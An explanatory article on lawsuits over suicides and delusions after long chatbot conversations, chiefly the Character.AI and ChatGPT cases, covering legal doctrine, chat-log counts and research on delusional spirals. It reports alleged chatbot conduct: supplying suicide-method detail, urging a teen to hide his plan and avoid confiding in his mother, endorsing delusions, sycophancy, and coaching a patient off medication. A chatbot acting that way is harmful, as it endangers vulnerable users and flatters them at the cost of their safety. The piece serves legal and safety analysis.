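# Companion chatbot harm lawsuits: was it the user's vulnerability or the model's design?

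## The lawsuits and the question they dispute

Companion chatbot harm lawsuits are civil suits over suicides, delusions and other injuries that followed long conversations with an AI chatbot. A companion chatbot is one that people use for company or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots for that purpose, such as Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some users confide in it. Most of the people suing are bereaved parents and spouses, and some are users who survived. They say the companies designed the chatbots in a way that made the harm predictable. The companies point to the users' earlier troubles and say they used the chatbots in ways the companies' terms forbade.

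The first lawsuit alleging harm from a companion chatbot was filed in October 2024. By July 2026, OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers had told a California judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

### How a case of this kind proceeds

A plaintiff opens a civil suit with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff says happened and which legal claims follow from it. The defendant may respond with an answer, which admits or denies the allegations and raises defences. Before answering, the defendant may try to end the case with a motion to dismiss in federal court, or with a near equivalent, the demurrer, in California's state courts. In either one, the defendant argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every fact alleged in the complaint were true,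 so the judge has to assume that those facts are true.

In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a California judge, McLaughlin (2023), accepted as true the plaintiffs' allegation that the Uber app is a "product". McLaughlin let the product liability claim go ahead and left for later whether the plaintiffs could produce any evidence for the allegation. Most of what the public knows about the chatbot cases likewise comes from allegations in complaints, which no trial has tested.

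If the judge lets a case proceed, the parties can go ahead with discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. FIRE, a free-speech group, notes with some regret in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. That gives a company one reason to settle before its internal records come out.

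The claims mostly rest on negligence or strict liability. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct, and a court can impose it without proof of negligence or ill intent, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Plaintiffs usually allege a design defect, meaning a flaw in the maker's plan for the product that makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. They often add that the maker failed to warn of the danger.

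John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, objects to strict liability for AI because it presumes that courts can weigh all the consequences of making a company pay regardless of fault, including benefits that no single case reveals. His objection is about which rule serves society best, not whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death.

### The Character.AI cases

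Megan Garcia filed the first suit in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024, at 14, after growing attached to Character.AI bots, one of them modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which now employs both men. Her central claim, as Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* summarizes it, was that the company knew its design would harm a significant number of minors and deliberately sought underage users. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that her son's relationship with the bot drew him away from his family, that the platform did not respond adequately when he began to write about harming himself, and that he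 was exchanging messages with the bot in the moments before he died. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go forward, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

She never had to prove them, because on 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", according to the filing quoted by Dawn. The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or, for good cause, to reopen the suit. The defendants also agreed to settle four other suits, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Associated Press (2026) reported that none of the filings disclose the terms. It is also slightly unclear whether the settlements cover every federal Character.AI case. Two months earlier, the families' lawyers had counted six in a petition attached to the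 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), but the reported settlements cover five.

A settlement on secret terms is weak evidence for either side. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more than the settlement and do more damage to its reputation. The joint statement that followed, in which Character.AI and the families' lawyers praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety, is also weak evidence, because parties negotiate that kind of language. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence-side lawyers and published on Mondaq, points out that the case ended before the court reached the merits. No court decided whether Character.AI's design contributed to Setzer's death.

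### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. They brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They cite Adam's chat logs to support their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their further allegation that OpenAI chose not to apply an available safeguard (any training, filter, warning or cut-off meant to stop harmful responses) to conversations about self-harm, although it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies the claims and attributes the harm, "in whole or in part", to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, according to an NBC News passage reproduced in Hindustan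 Times' *From murders to suicides*.

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had brought Garcia's case, filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. All seven concern GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that the Raines also blame, and harms that arose in or after April 2025.

| Suit | User and age | Harm alleged | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Death | Los Angeles |
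| Fox | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | Death | Los Angeles |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Death | San Francisco |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26 or 32 | Death | San Francisco |
| Madden | Hannah Madden, 32 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusions | Los Angeles |

These details come from the petition the plaintiffs' lawyers filed eight days later. It gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, and it lists wrongful death claims for Madden and Irwin, who are both alive. It also attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, including Adam Raine, in nearly identical words. The summaries look like copies of one template. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on a law professors' blog, describes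 the petition as "a partisan presentation", which is fair. The petition is useful for establishing who sued and where, but it is a poor source for what each person went through.

In the four death cases from November, the lawyers also claim negligence per se, the theory that breaking a safety statute is itself negligent. The statute is California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide.

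In the petition, the lawyers requested coordination, which puts cases from several California courts before one judge. That judge manages evidence-gathering and motions for all the cases together, so that the parties do not question the same witness repeatedly or receive conflicting rulings. The cases stay separate and can still go to separate trials. The lawyers argued that the eight cases were alike in almost every way that mattered. They also noted that no product liability case over chatbot harm had ever gone to trial, so the judge would have little precedent to follow.

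Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it in an order of 3 February. By then there were four more suits, and he coordinated twelve in all under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431 (from here on, the coordinated ChatGPT cases). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), published the day before the written order, reported thirteen. The difference is probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which Murphy declined to include because he had no information that the parties had received proper notice.

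OpenAI filed a brief in support of coordination, which most of the plaintiffs also supported. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself in August 2025. The law firm Edelson filed both of those suits. Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. He also halted all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over, and in the meantime he barred discovery motions and further proceedings on pleading challenges. His order made OpenAI's own scheduled motion for a stay moot.

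The proceeding has since grown. At the hearing of 24 July 2026, the judge was beginning to plan for litigation that, according to Swift, could last years. Berg (2026), in *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, reported that a man with bipolar disorder had sued on 1 July, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. On 14 October, the group now named Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco, which the group expects to join the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, discuss these alongside the suits that eight state attorneys general filed the same day and the one that Florida filed in June. In a later complaint, the parents of Bowen Wan, who was 31, allege that ChatGPT guided their daughter off her seizure drug and urged her to keep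 the plan from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

Other suits are in federal court, including one that Soelberg's estate filed in San Francisco, separate from the bank's state suit for his mother's estate. Relatives of people who died in shootings in Florida and Canada have also sued, and there the dispute is largely about what OpenAI owed to strangers whom a user might attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's position that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports its argument that a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities does not extend to it. These cases are relevant here mainly as a contrast to the suits that Garcia and the Raines began,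 in which the chatbot's user was the person harmed.

### Two descriptions of the same death

A chatbot user's suicide can be described as the act of a person in serious distress who happened to be talking to a chatbot, or as the result of a product failure that the maker could have predicted. Lawyers tend to argue as though only one of these descriptions could be true, but both can be. If a man with poor balance falls down a staircase that has no handrail, his balance and the missing rail both explain the fall. The rail is still necessary even though most people use the same stairs without trouble.

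The dispute involves two separate questions: whether this user would have lived if the chatbot had had better safeguards, and whether a less troubled person would have come to harm from the same chatbot. A company may be right that almost nobody else would have been harmed, and the family may still be right that better safeguards would have saved this person. Even OpenAI's answer to the Raines uses the phrase "in whole or in part", which is probably lawyers' caution but is also logically correct, because it allows for more than one cause.

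The plaintiffs give different accounts of whether the user was already vulnerable. In a Tech Justice Law press release (2026), lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, one of the October plaintiffs, describe a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. The man who sued in July makes his bipolar disorder part of his case, saying that he was ill and the chatbot made him worse. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness as well as his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). A company that answers "the user was already vulnerable" contradicts the Habib complaint. The July plaintiff already says he was ill, so the dispute in his case has to be about what the chatbot added.

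Descriptions of one person can differ just as much. JURIST reports that Sewell Setzer "had been struggling with his mental health" when the bot allegedly encouraged him to die. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described an obedient, deeply kind boy who loved music and spent his last months being manipulated by chatbots. Both descriptions may be accurate. He may have been struggling before the conversations, because of them, or both, and the order of events matters a great deal to the outcome.

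The same conversations can raise different causal questions about different deaths. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the Soelberg estate's suit because the state case over the death of Soelberg's mother, Adams, covered the same ground. Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged paranoia and violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged paranoia and self-harm in a way that caused her son's suicide. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the passage. The ruling was procedural, but the distinction applies more widely, because a claim that a chatbot is "dangerous" settles little unless it specifies which response to which user led to which harm.

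The word "predictable" in the second description relies on the idea of a disposition, which here means a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way in given circumstances, even rare ones. The standard example in philosophy is a fragile glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a model might give sound replies in nearly all conversations and still tend to go along with a user who begins to write about dying after weeks of intimate talk.

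A single chat log cannot establish a disposition, because it records what the model wrote once. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same message can get a different reply another day. The failure was predictable if other users in the same state would tend to get similar responses and the company could have found this out beforehand. A family that proves this must still show that the responses contributed to the particular death. The rarity of such conversations is a poor defence by itself, because a model can have a strong disposition that is seldom triggered.

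Anyone who judges such a dispute, in a courtroom or outside one, therefore has several questions to answer, and it is sensible to take them in this order:

1. What did the user and the chatbot write to each other, and how much of it do the published extracts show?
2. What exactly is on trial: the chatbot's design, the words it produced, or the way the company marketed it?
3. Was the design defective?
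4. Did the harm come from a use that the maker forbade or could not foresee?
5. Did it come from the user's existing condition or circumstances, and would it have happened without the chatbot?
6. If very few users come to harm, what does that low rate show about the model?
7. Does the model behave as the plaintiffs allege when someone tests it in the same circumstances?

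## Reading the chat logs

In the chatbot cases, both sides can often quote from a log of thousands of messages. Most suicides leave no full record of what other people said to the person in the months before. The Raine case is a good test of what reading such a log can settle, because the family's lawyers and OpenAI have each published counts from the same log, and the counts seem at first to contradict each other.

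### Two accounts of one log

The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many, between September 2024 and his death on 11 April 2025. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation classifier, a separate program that scores messages for content such as violence or self-harm, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025 repeats all these figures.

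Slightly more than half of the flags, 196 of 377, had a score of 50% or less, so a flag was often a weak signal. It is also unclear where the scores came from. The lawyers present them as what OpenAI's systems recorded while Adam was typing, but they filed suit before discovery could have given them the company's internal records. They may have run his messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers, in which case the scores show what OpenAI could have detected but not what it did detect.

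Adam's use of ChatGPT grew quickly. The lawyers say it averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025 and eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a news alert that presents the amended complaint from the family's side, gives monthly figures. The last column below is calculated by multiplication.

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language | Implied chats per day with self-harm language |
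|---|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% | Fewer than 1 |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 |
| April | 300 | 17% | 51 |

The family's side and TIME both call this a tenfold increase, which is right for the share of such chats. Their number rose far more, because Adam was also chatting more. But 51 a day is over 350 a week, while the classifier supposedly flagged "over 20" messages a week in April, so the two measures must be counting different things. The broader measure probably includes ChatGPT's replies, since Adam mentioned suicide only 213 times in the whole period.

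The news alert also links the growth to OpenAI's February 2025 change to ChatGPT's guidelines. The timing fits, but Adam's condition was getting worse in the same weeks, and one person's log is not enough to separate the two explanations.

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. It argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also claimed that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", a phrase from the filing that Insurance Journal (2025) quotes. On its website the same day, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. (OpenAI also relies on Adam's earlier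 risk factors and on his alleged bypassing of safeguards, which are separate defences.)

The public cannot check either account because OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal, and only the judge and the parties can read them. By 17 December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what should become public. OpenAI is right that the family's extracts are selective, as extracts in a complaint always are. But most of the context OpenAI cites is in the sealed transcripts, so the public has only OpenAI's description of it.

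### How both counts can be accurate

The family does not seem to deny that ChatGPT often recommended help. According to press reporting copied in the AI Incident Database, Adam's father saw helpline messages in the chats "again and again". The *Complaint* describes a pattern in which ChatGPT gave detailed information about suicide methods while sometimes adding crisis resources. A reply that did both belongs in OpenAI's count and in the family's. Asking separately whether each reply pointed to help and whether it assisted with the harm sorts the replies better than either total does.

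| Type of reply | Counts as a referral | Counts as assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a helpline and declines to go further | Yes | No |
| Recommends a helpline and answers the dangerous question | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the dangerous question only | No | Yes |
| Offers sympathy and carries on talking | No | No |

OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is the sum of the first two rows, so we can't tell from it how many replies fall in the second. It also lacks a denominator. If there were exactly 100 referrals, and each answered a different one of the 377 flagged messages, the other 277 got none. That might be tolerable if those 277 had low scores and very bad if they included the 23 above 90%, but we can't tell from either side's totals which messages got no referral.

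A count of the times ChatGPT referred Adam to other people also leaves out the replies that discouraged him from talking to them. OpenAI notes in its answer, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted. The family's lawyers quote a reply from late March, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, in which ChatGPT told him it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. If both passages are genuine, ChatGPT sometimes encouraged him to turn to other people and at least once discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

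The family's figure of 1,275 mentions of suicide probably includes some from the replies that OpenAI cites in its defence, because a reply that gives the number of a suicide hotline mentions suicide. ChatGPT also tends to write more than its users, which could explain part of the six-to-one ratio. The figure does show that suicide became a major subject of the conversations, but not what ChatGPT wrote about it.

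The Washington Post made a third count, using account data that the family's lawyers supplied, and found 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. That is well short of 100, but the definitions may differ. OpenAI might count a suggestion to talk to a relative as a referral, while the Post might not count it as a warning. The counts may also cover different periods. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's count covers about nine months of use, whereas the lawyers date Adam's regular use from September 2024, a little over seven months before he died.

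### What 99% safe means over 100 exchanges

There is also a mathematical reason to expect many safe replies and a serious failure in one log. Suppose a model responds safely in 99% of risky exchanges, and each exchange is independent of the others, like separate tosses of a coin. The chance that two in a row are safe is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that all 100 are safe is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. So the chance of at least one failure is:

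1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a model has a 1% chance of responding unsafely in each exchange, independent of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe response passes one half at 69 exchanges. Over 377 exchanges, the number of flagged messages in the Raine case, it is about 98%. To keep the risk below 5% over 100 exchanges, a company would need a model that responds safely about 99.95% of the time.

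This weakens the inferences both sides like to draw. ChatGPT may well have failed badly at some point even if it also made a hundred good referrals, but a single terrible reply doesn't show that it usually failed. The 99% is only an example, and no one has measured the actual rate for Adam's conversations.

The assumption that replies are independent is doubtful in one long conversation. A chatbot generates each reply from the text so far, including its own earlier replies, so once it has helped with something it should have refused, that help influences the next reply. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found a pattern of this kind in the logs of 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how far each delusional message raised the odds of later ones. A user's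 delusional message affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker immediate effect on its later output, but that effect took about 2.5 of its turns to halve. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion (an increase of 1.09 in the log-odds).

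Delusions differ from suicide, but this effect probably occurs in replies about suicide too. It can raise or lower the 63% figure, depending on how the failures are distributed. If the model still responds safely in 99% of all risky exchanges but its failures are clustered, fewer conversations contain a failure. In the extreme case, where every exchange in a conversation fails or none does, only 1% of conversations contain any failure, but each of those contains 100. In a milder case, where a conversation consists of ten blocks of ten exchanges that succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. Clustering therefore means that most users see no failures, while the few who do see many more.

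The chance of at least one failure rises if the 99% rate of safe responses applies only early in a conversation. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes an OpenAI blog post acknowledging that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. If a model responded safely 99% of the time in the first 50 risky exchanges and 95% of the time in the next 50, the chance of at least one failure would be about 95%. Users can also increase the risk by asking again after each refusal, because every new exchange is another chance for the model to fail.

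Most of the replies that the Raines' lawyers quote come from the last month of Adam's life, which looks more like clustering or decline than a steady 1%. But lawyers choose extracts for their severity, and Adam's questions were also becoming more dangerous. Telling these explanations apart would require the full log.

### A procedure for reading a log

Someone with the full log should begin by putting every message in order and recording its time, the version of the model, what the chatbot's memory feature had stored by then, and any gaps. The *Complaint* shows why this is necessary. It gives two dates for an exchange in which ChatGPT offered to help write a farewell letter. One passage places it five days before Adam's death, and another places it on 10 April, the day before he died. The difference affects how much time anyone had to step in.

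A reader can then mark who introduced each theme. By the lawyers' own account, Adam raised suicide first, no later than December 2024. They allege that on 27 March he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. ChatGPT seems to have introduced secrecy in that exchange, although three days earlier Adam had asked whether anyone would notice an injury, so the idea of concealment may have been his. The farewell letter was apparently Adam's idea too, because the lawyers quote a message, set out well before ChatGPT's offer, in which he said he was about to write one. Still, who introduced a theme matters more to causation than the ratio of 1,275 to 213 does, because a chatbot that repeats a user's idea adds less than one that supplies a new idea.

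Each reply then needs separate entries for refusal, referral and assistance, as in the table above. When assistance follows a refusal by a few messages, the reader should record both, along with what the user wrote in between. A summary such as "ChatGPT initially refused" is accurate but of little use without the next few messages.

The remaining entries record what the system detected and what it then did. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations, whatever the classifier's score, and that a photograph he sent shortly before his death, which should have been alarming, scored 0% for self-harm. These are different faults. When a message scored above 90%, the classifier worked but the system did not end the conversation. With the photograph, the classifier missed the danger, so a rule that ended conversations after a high score would not have applied.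 Recording both cases as "no intervention" loses a distinction that an engineer, and probably a jury, would need.

### What researchers found in other users' logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did this exercise on a larger scale in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The Stanford-led team collected logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, or from their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations and appear to be essentially the same logs Mehta and colleagues used. The researchers read samples, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and had a language model apply the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context.

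The researchers checked the model's labels against human judgements of 560 messages and found 77.9% accuracy. Agreement beyond chance was moderate (a kappa of 0.566, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the human raters agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.613. For the most sensitive labels, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 apparent expressions of suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 apparent expressions of violent thoughts. OpenAI's classifier is a different program, but these errors are a good reason not to treat its 377 flags as confirmed disclosures.

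After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases. They discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven of the 69. These categories overlap, so the same conversation can contain evidence of both care and danger. Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, and they coded acknowledging feelings separately from facilitating self-harm. The Raines' lawyers tend to conflate the two when they treat ChatGPT's "validation" as harmful in itself.

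The results for violent thoughts are less clear because the paper gives two conflicting figures. It reports in one place that the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases, and in another that they encouraged it in 33.3%. The second figure is probably right. The paper also reports that chatbots *discouraged* violence in 16.7% of cases, and someone may have copied that number, rounded, into the wrong sentence.

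The sample is a serious limitation. The researchers found participants through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, through public announcements and through journalists. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions or were not in English. Only four participants gave their age and sex, and all four were between 30 and 55, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to teenagers. The researchers had no official diagnoses and no comparison group of unharmed users. They thank Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, for helping connect them with participants, and they report API credits and a gift from OpenAI.

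For these reasons, 9.9% is not an estimate of how often chatbots encourage self-harm when users in general disclose suicidal thoughts. People who received good replies had little reason to join a support group or donate their logs. The study does support the narrower claim that failures of the kind the Raines allege also occurred in other people's conversations. In the study, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case.

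Mehta and colleagues then asked whether users or chatbots drove the delusions. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. This is evidence that chatbots do more than reflect what a troubled person brings to them, but it does not prove that they worsened anyone's beliefs. The method tests whether earlier chatbot messages help predict later user messages, and something outside the log, such as a week without sleep, could affect both. The labelling program also read three earlier messages before judging each one, which could make neighbouring labels too similar and exaggerate how long the influence lasts. The researchers say the best test would be an experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour, but that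 running one on people at risk of delusions would be unethical.

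## Deciding what is on trial: the design, the words or the marketing

A chatbot's harmful reply can support a claim about how the company built the chatbot, about the words themselves, or about what the company had told the public. Plaintiffs can combine these claims, as Megan Garcia did, but it is useful to separate them because the user's condition is central to some and almost irrelevant to others.

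| What is on trial | Example of a complaint | What the user's condition affects |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The app never checked the user's age | Whether a better design would have prevented this user's harm |
| Words | A reply encouraged the user to hurt himself | Whether the reply changed what this user did, if the law allows a claim over words at all |
| Marketing, in a family's suit | The company called the chatbot safe | Whether the claim misled and harmed this user |
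| Marketing, in a state's suit | The company called the chatbot safe | Very little, if the state only has to show that the claim was likely to mislead |

### What the judge decided in Garcia

Judge Anne Conway had to separate design from words when the defendants asked her to dismiss Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She signed her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), on 20 May 2025. The defendants' two main arguments were that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because users have a right to receive the text that Character.AI's characters produce, and that product liability law did not apply, because the app is a service.

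Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, just as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge, on behalf of young men, an Oklahoma law that stopped them from buying beer. She noted that the chatbot has no speech rights of its own because it is not a person. But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output counts as speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which have received First Amendment protection. Conway objected that the defendants never explained which shared feature earned the protection. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas, through dialogue and plot among other things. A chatbot's replies are generated by a large language model (LLM), and the defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

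Judge Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered how platforms remove posts. An algorithm written to delete posts that support some position carries out the choice of the platform's owners. But if the owners tell an AI to delete whatever is "hateful" and leave the judgement to it, perhaps no person has chosen to exclude any particular message. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that AI's decisions, and she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

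That is much narrower than a ruling that the First Amendment leaves chatbots unprotected. The analogy to video games is stronger than the defendants' argument for it. Character.AI consists almost entirely of characters and dialogue, and a user can take ideas from a story whether or not anyone intended them. A fuller argument for the analogy might persuade another judge.

Conway had little guidance on whether the app is a product. Florida follows an older summary of American liability law that never defines "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. In one case she cited, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court rejected her product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. Courts disagree about social media. A California state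 judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state let product claims proceed over particular functions of several platforms. The closest case was a Florida suit in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it conveyed.

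Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content, and four other things as design: the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent material, and the characters' human mannerisms. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

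The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, treats the ruling as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to apply product liability to AI software. That may be right, but no other court has to follow a trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the settlement ended any chance of an appeal.

Conway's reasoning is also weak where it connects the two groups of allegations. She found that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", but everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design. If that were enough, the exception for ideas and expressions would exclude nothing. Each alleged defect needs its own explanation of how it caused the harm, and some of these explanations are weaker than they look. A reporting button would have helped only if somebody had used it. An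 age check that enforced the app's rating would have let Sewell in, because he was 14 and the rating allowed users aged 12 and over until August 2024. The check would have helped only with a higher age limit or a safer version for teenagers.

### Duty, deception and the claim she dismissed

Garcia's negligence claim required a duty of care, and the defendants argued that they owed Sewell none. Florida law does not usually hold people responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that control over the app was enough, but Conway found that she had cited no authority for this. Conway instead found a duty under a Florida rule that people whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take care if they can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, partly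 because Google employees had warned years earlier that users might read too much meaning into a model's text.

This kind of foreseeability concerns a danger to users in general, so the company did not need to know Sewell or anticipate his diagnosis of anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, which Garcia says came after he started using the app. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people can expect some of them to be in poor mental health. The user's condition therefore does little to defeat the duty of care, but it matters a great deal to causation.

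The deception claim necessarily involved Sewell's state of mind. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act requires a private plaintiff to show a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. Garcia pointed to characters that insisted they were real people and to others with labels such as "Psychologist". Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held licences. But she did allege that he believed the characters were real because he lacked the maturity to understand otherwise, and the claim survived on that basis. Here the user's vulnerability helps the plaintiff because it makes it more likely that he was deceived. Sewell's state of mind could still hurt her case at trial if the log contained messages showing that he knew he was talking to software.

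Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts reserve that claim for outrageous conduct, which typically involves offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's contact with the characters was through electronic devices. Conway added that the conduct was directed at Sewell and that his mother was not present. The lack of physical contact would be a problem for nearly any chatbot user who brought this claim in Florida.

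The judge let the claims against Google proceed on the theories that it had supplied a component of Character.AI and had knowingly assisted its makers. She did not decide whether the court had authority over the two founders, and gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that. She left defect and causation for trial.

### Where design ends and words begin

Conway's distinction works well for parts of a chatbot that an engineer could change without rewriting any of its sentences. An age check controls who can use the chatbot. A memory feature controls which earlier material the model receives along with a new message. A cut-off ends the conversation, whatever the next reply would have been.

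Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety, is harder to classify. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, treats it as design. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI built "a trained tendency toward agreement" into ChatGPT and that this tendency overwhelms the safeguards. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model that determine which words it is likely to produce. Because the company does this deliberately and before anyone uses the model, sycophancy looks like design, but the user encounters it only as words.

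Garcia gives Mayes some support. Conway listed mannerisms such as stuttering and "Uhm" as design, and these reach the user as text. So her idea of design covered more than buttons and age checks.

The best argument for treating sycophancy as speech is that a jury can't find a model too agreeable without judging what its sentences mean. Agreeing that a user's essay is good is harmless, while agreeing that he would be better off dead is terrible, and the only difference is the idea being agreed with. If plaintiffs can redescribe any harmful reply as the product of a trained tendency, the protection for ideas and expressions disappears. A publisher might also tend to favour bleak novels, and no court would call that a defect in the books.

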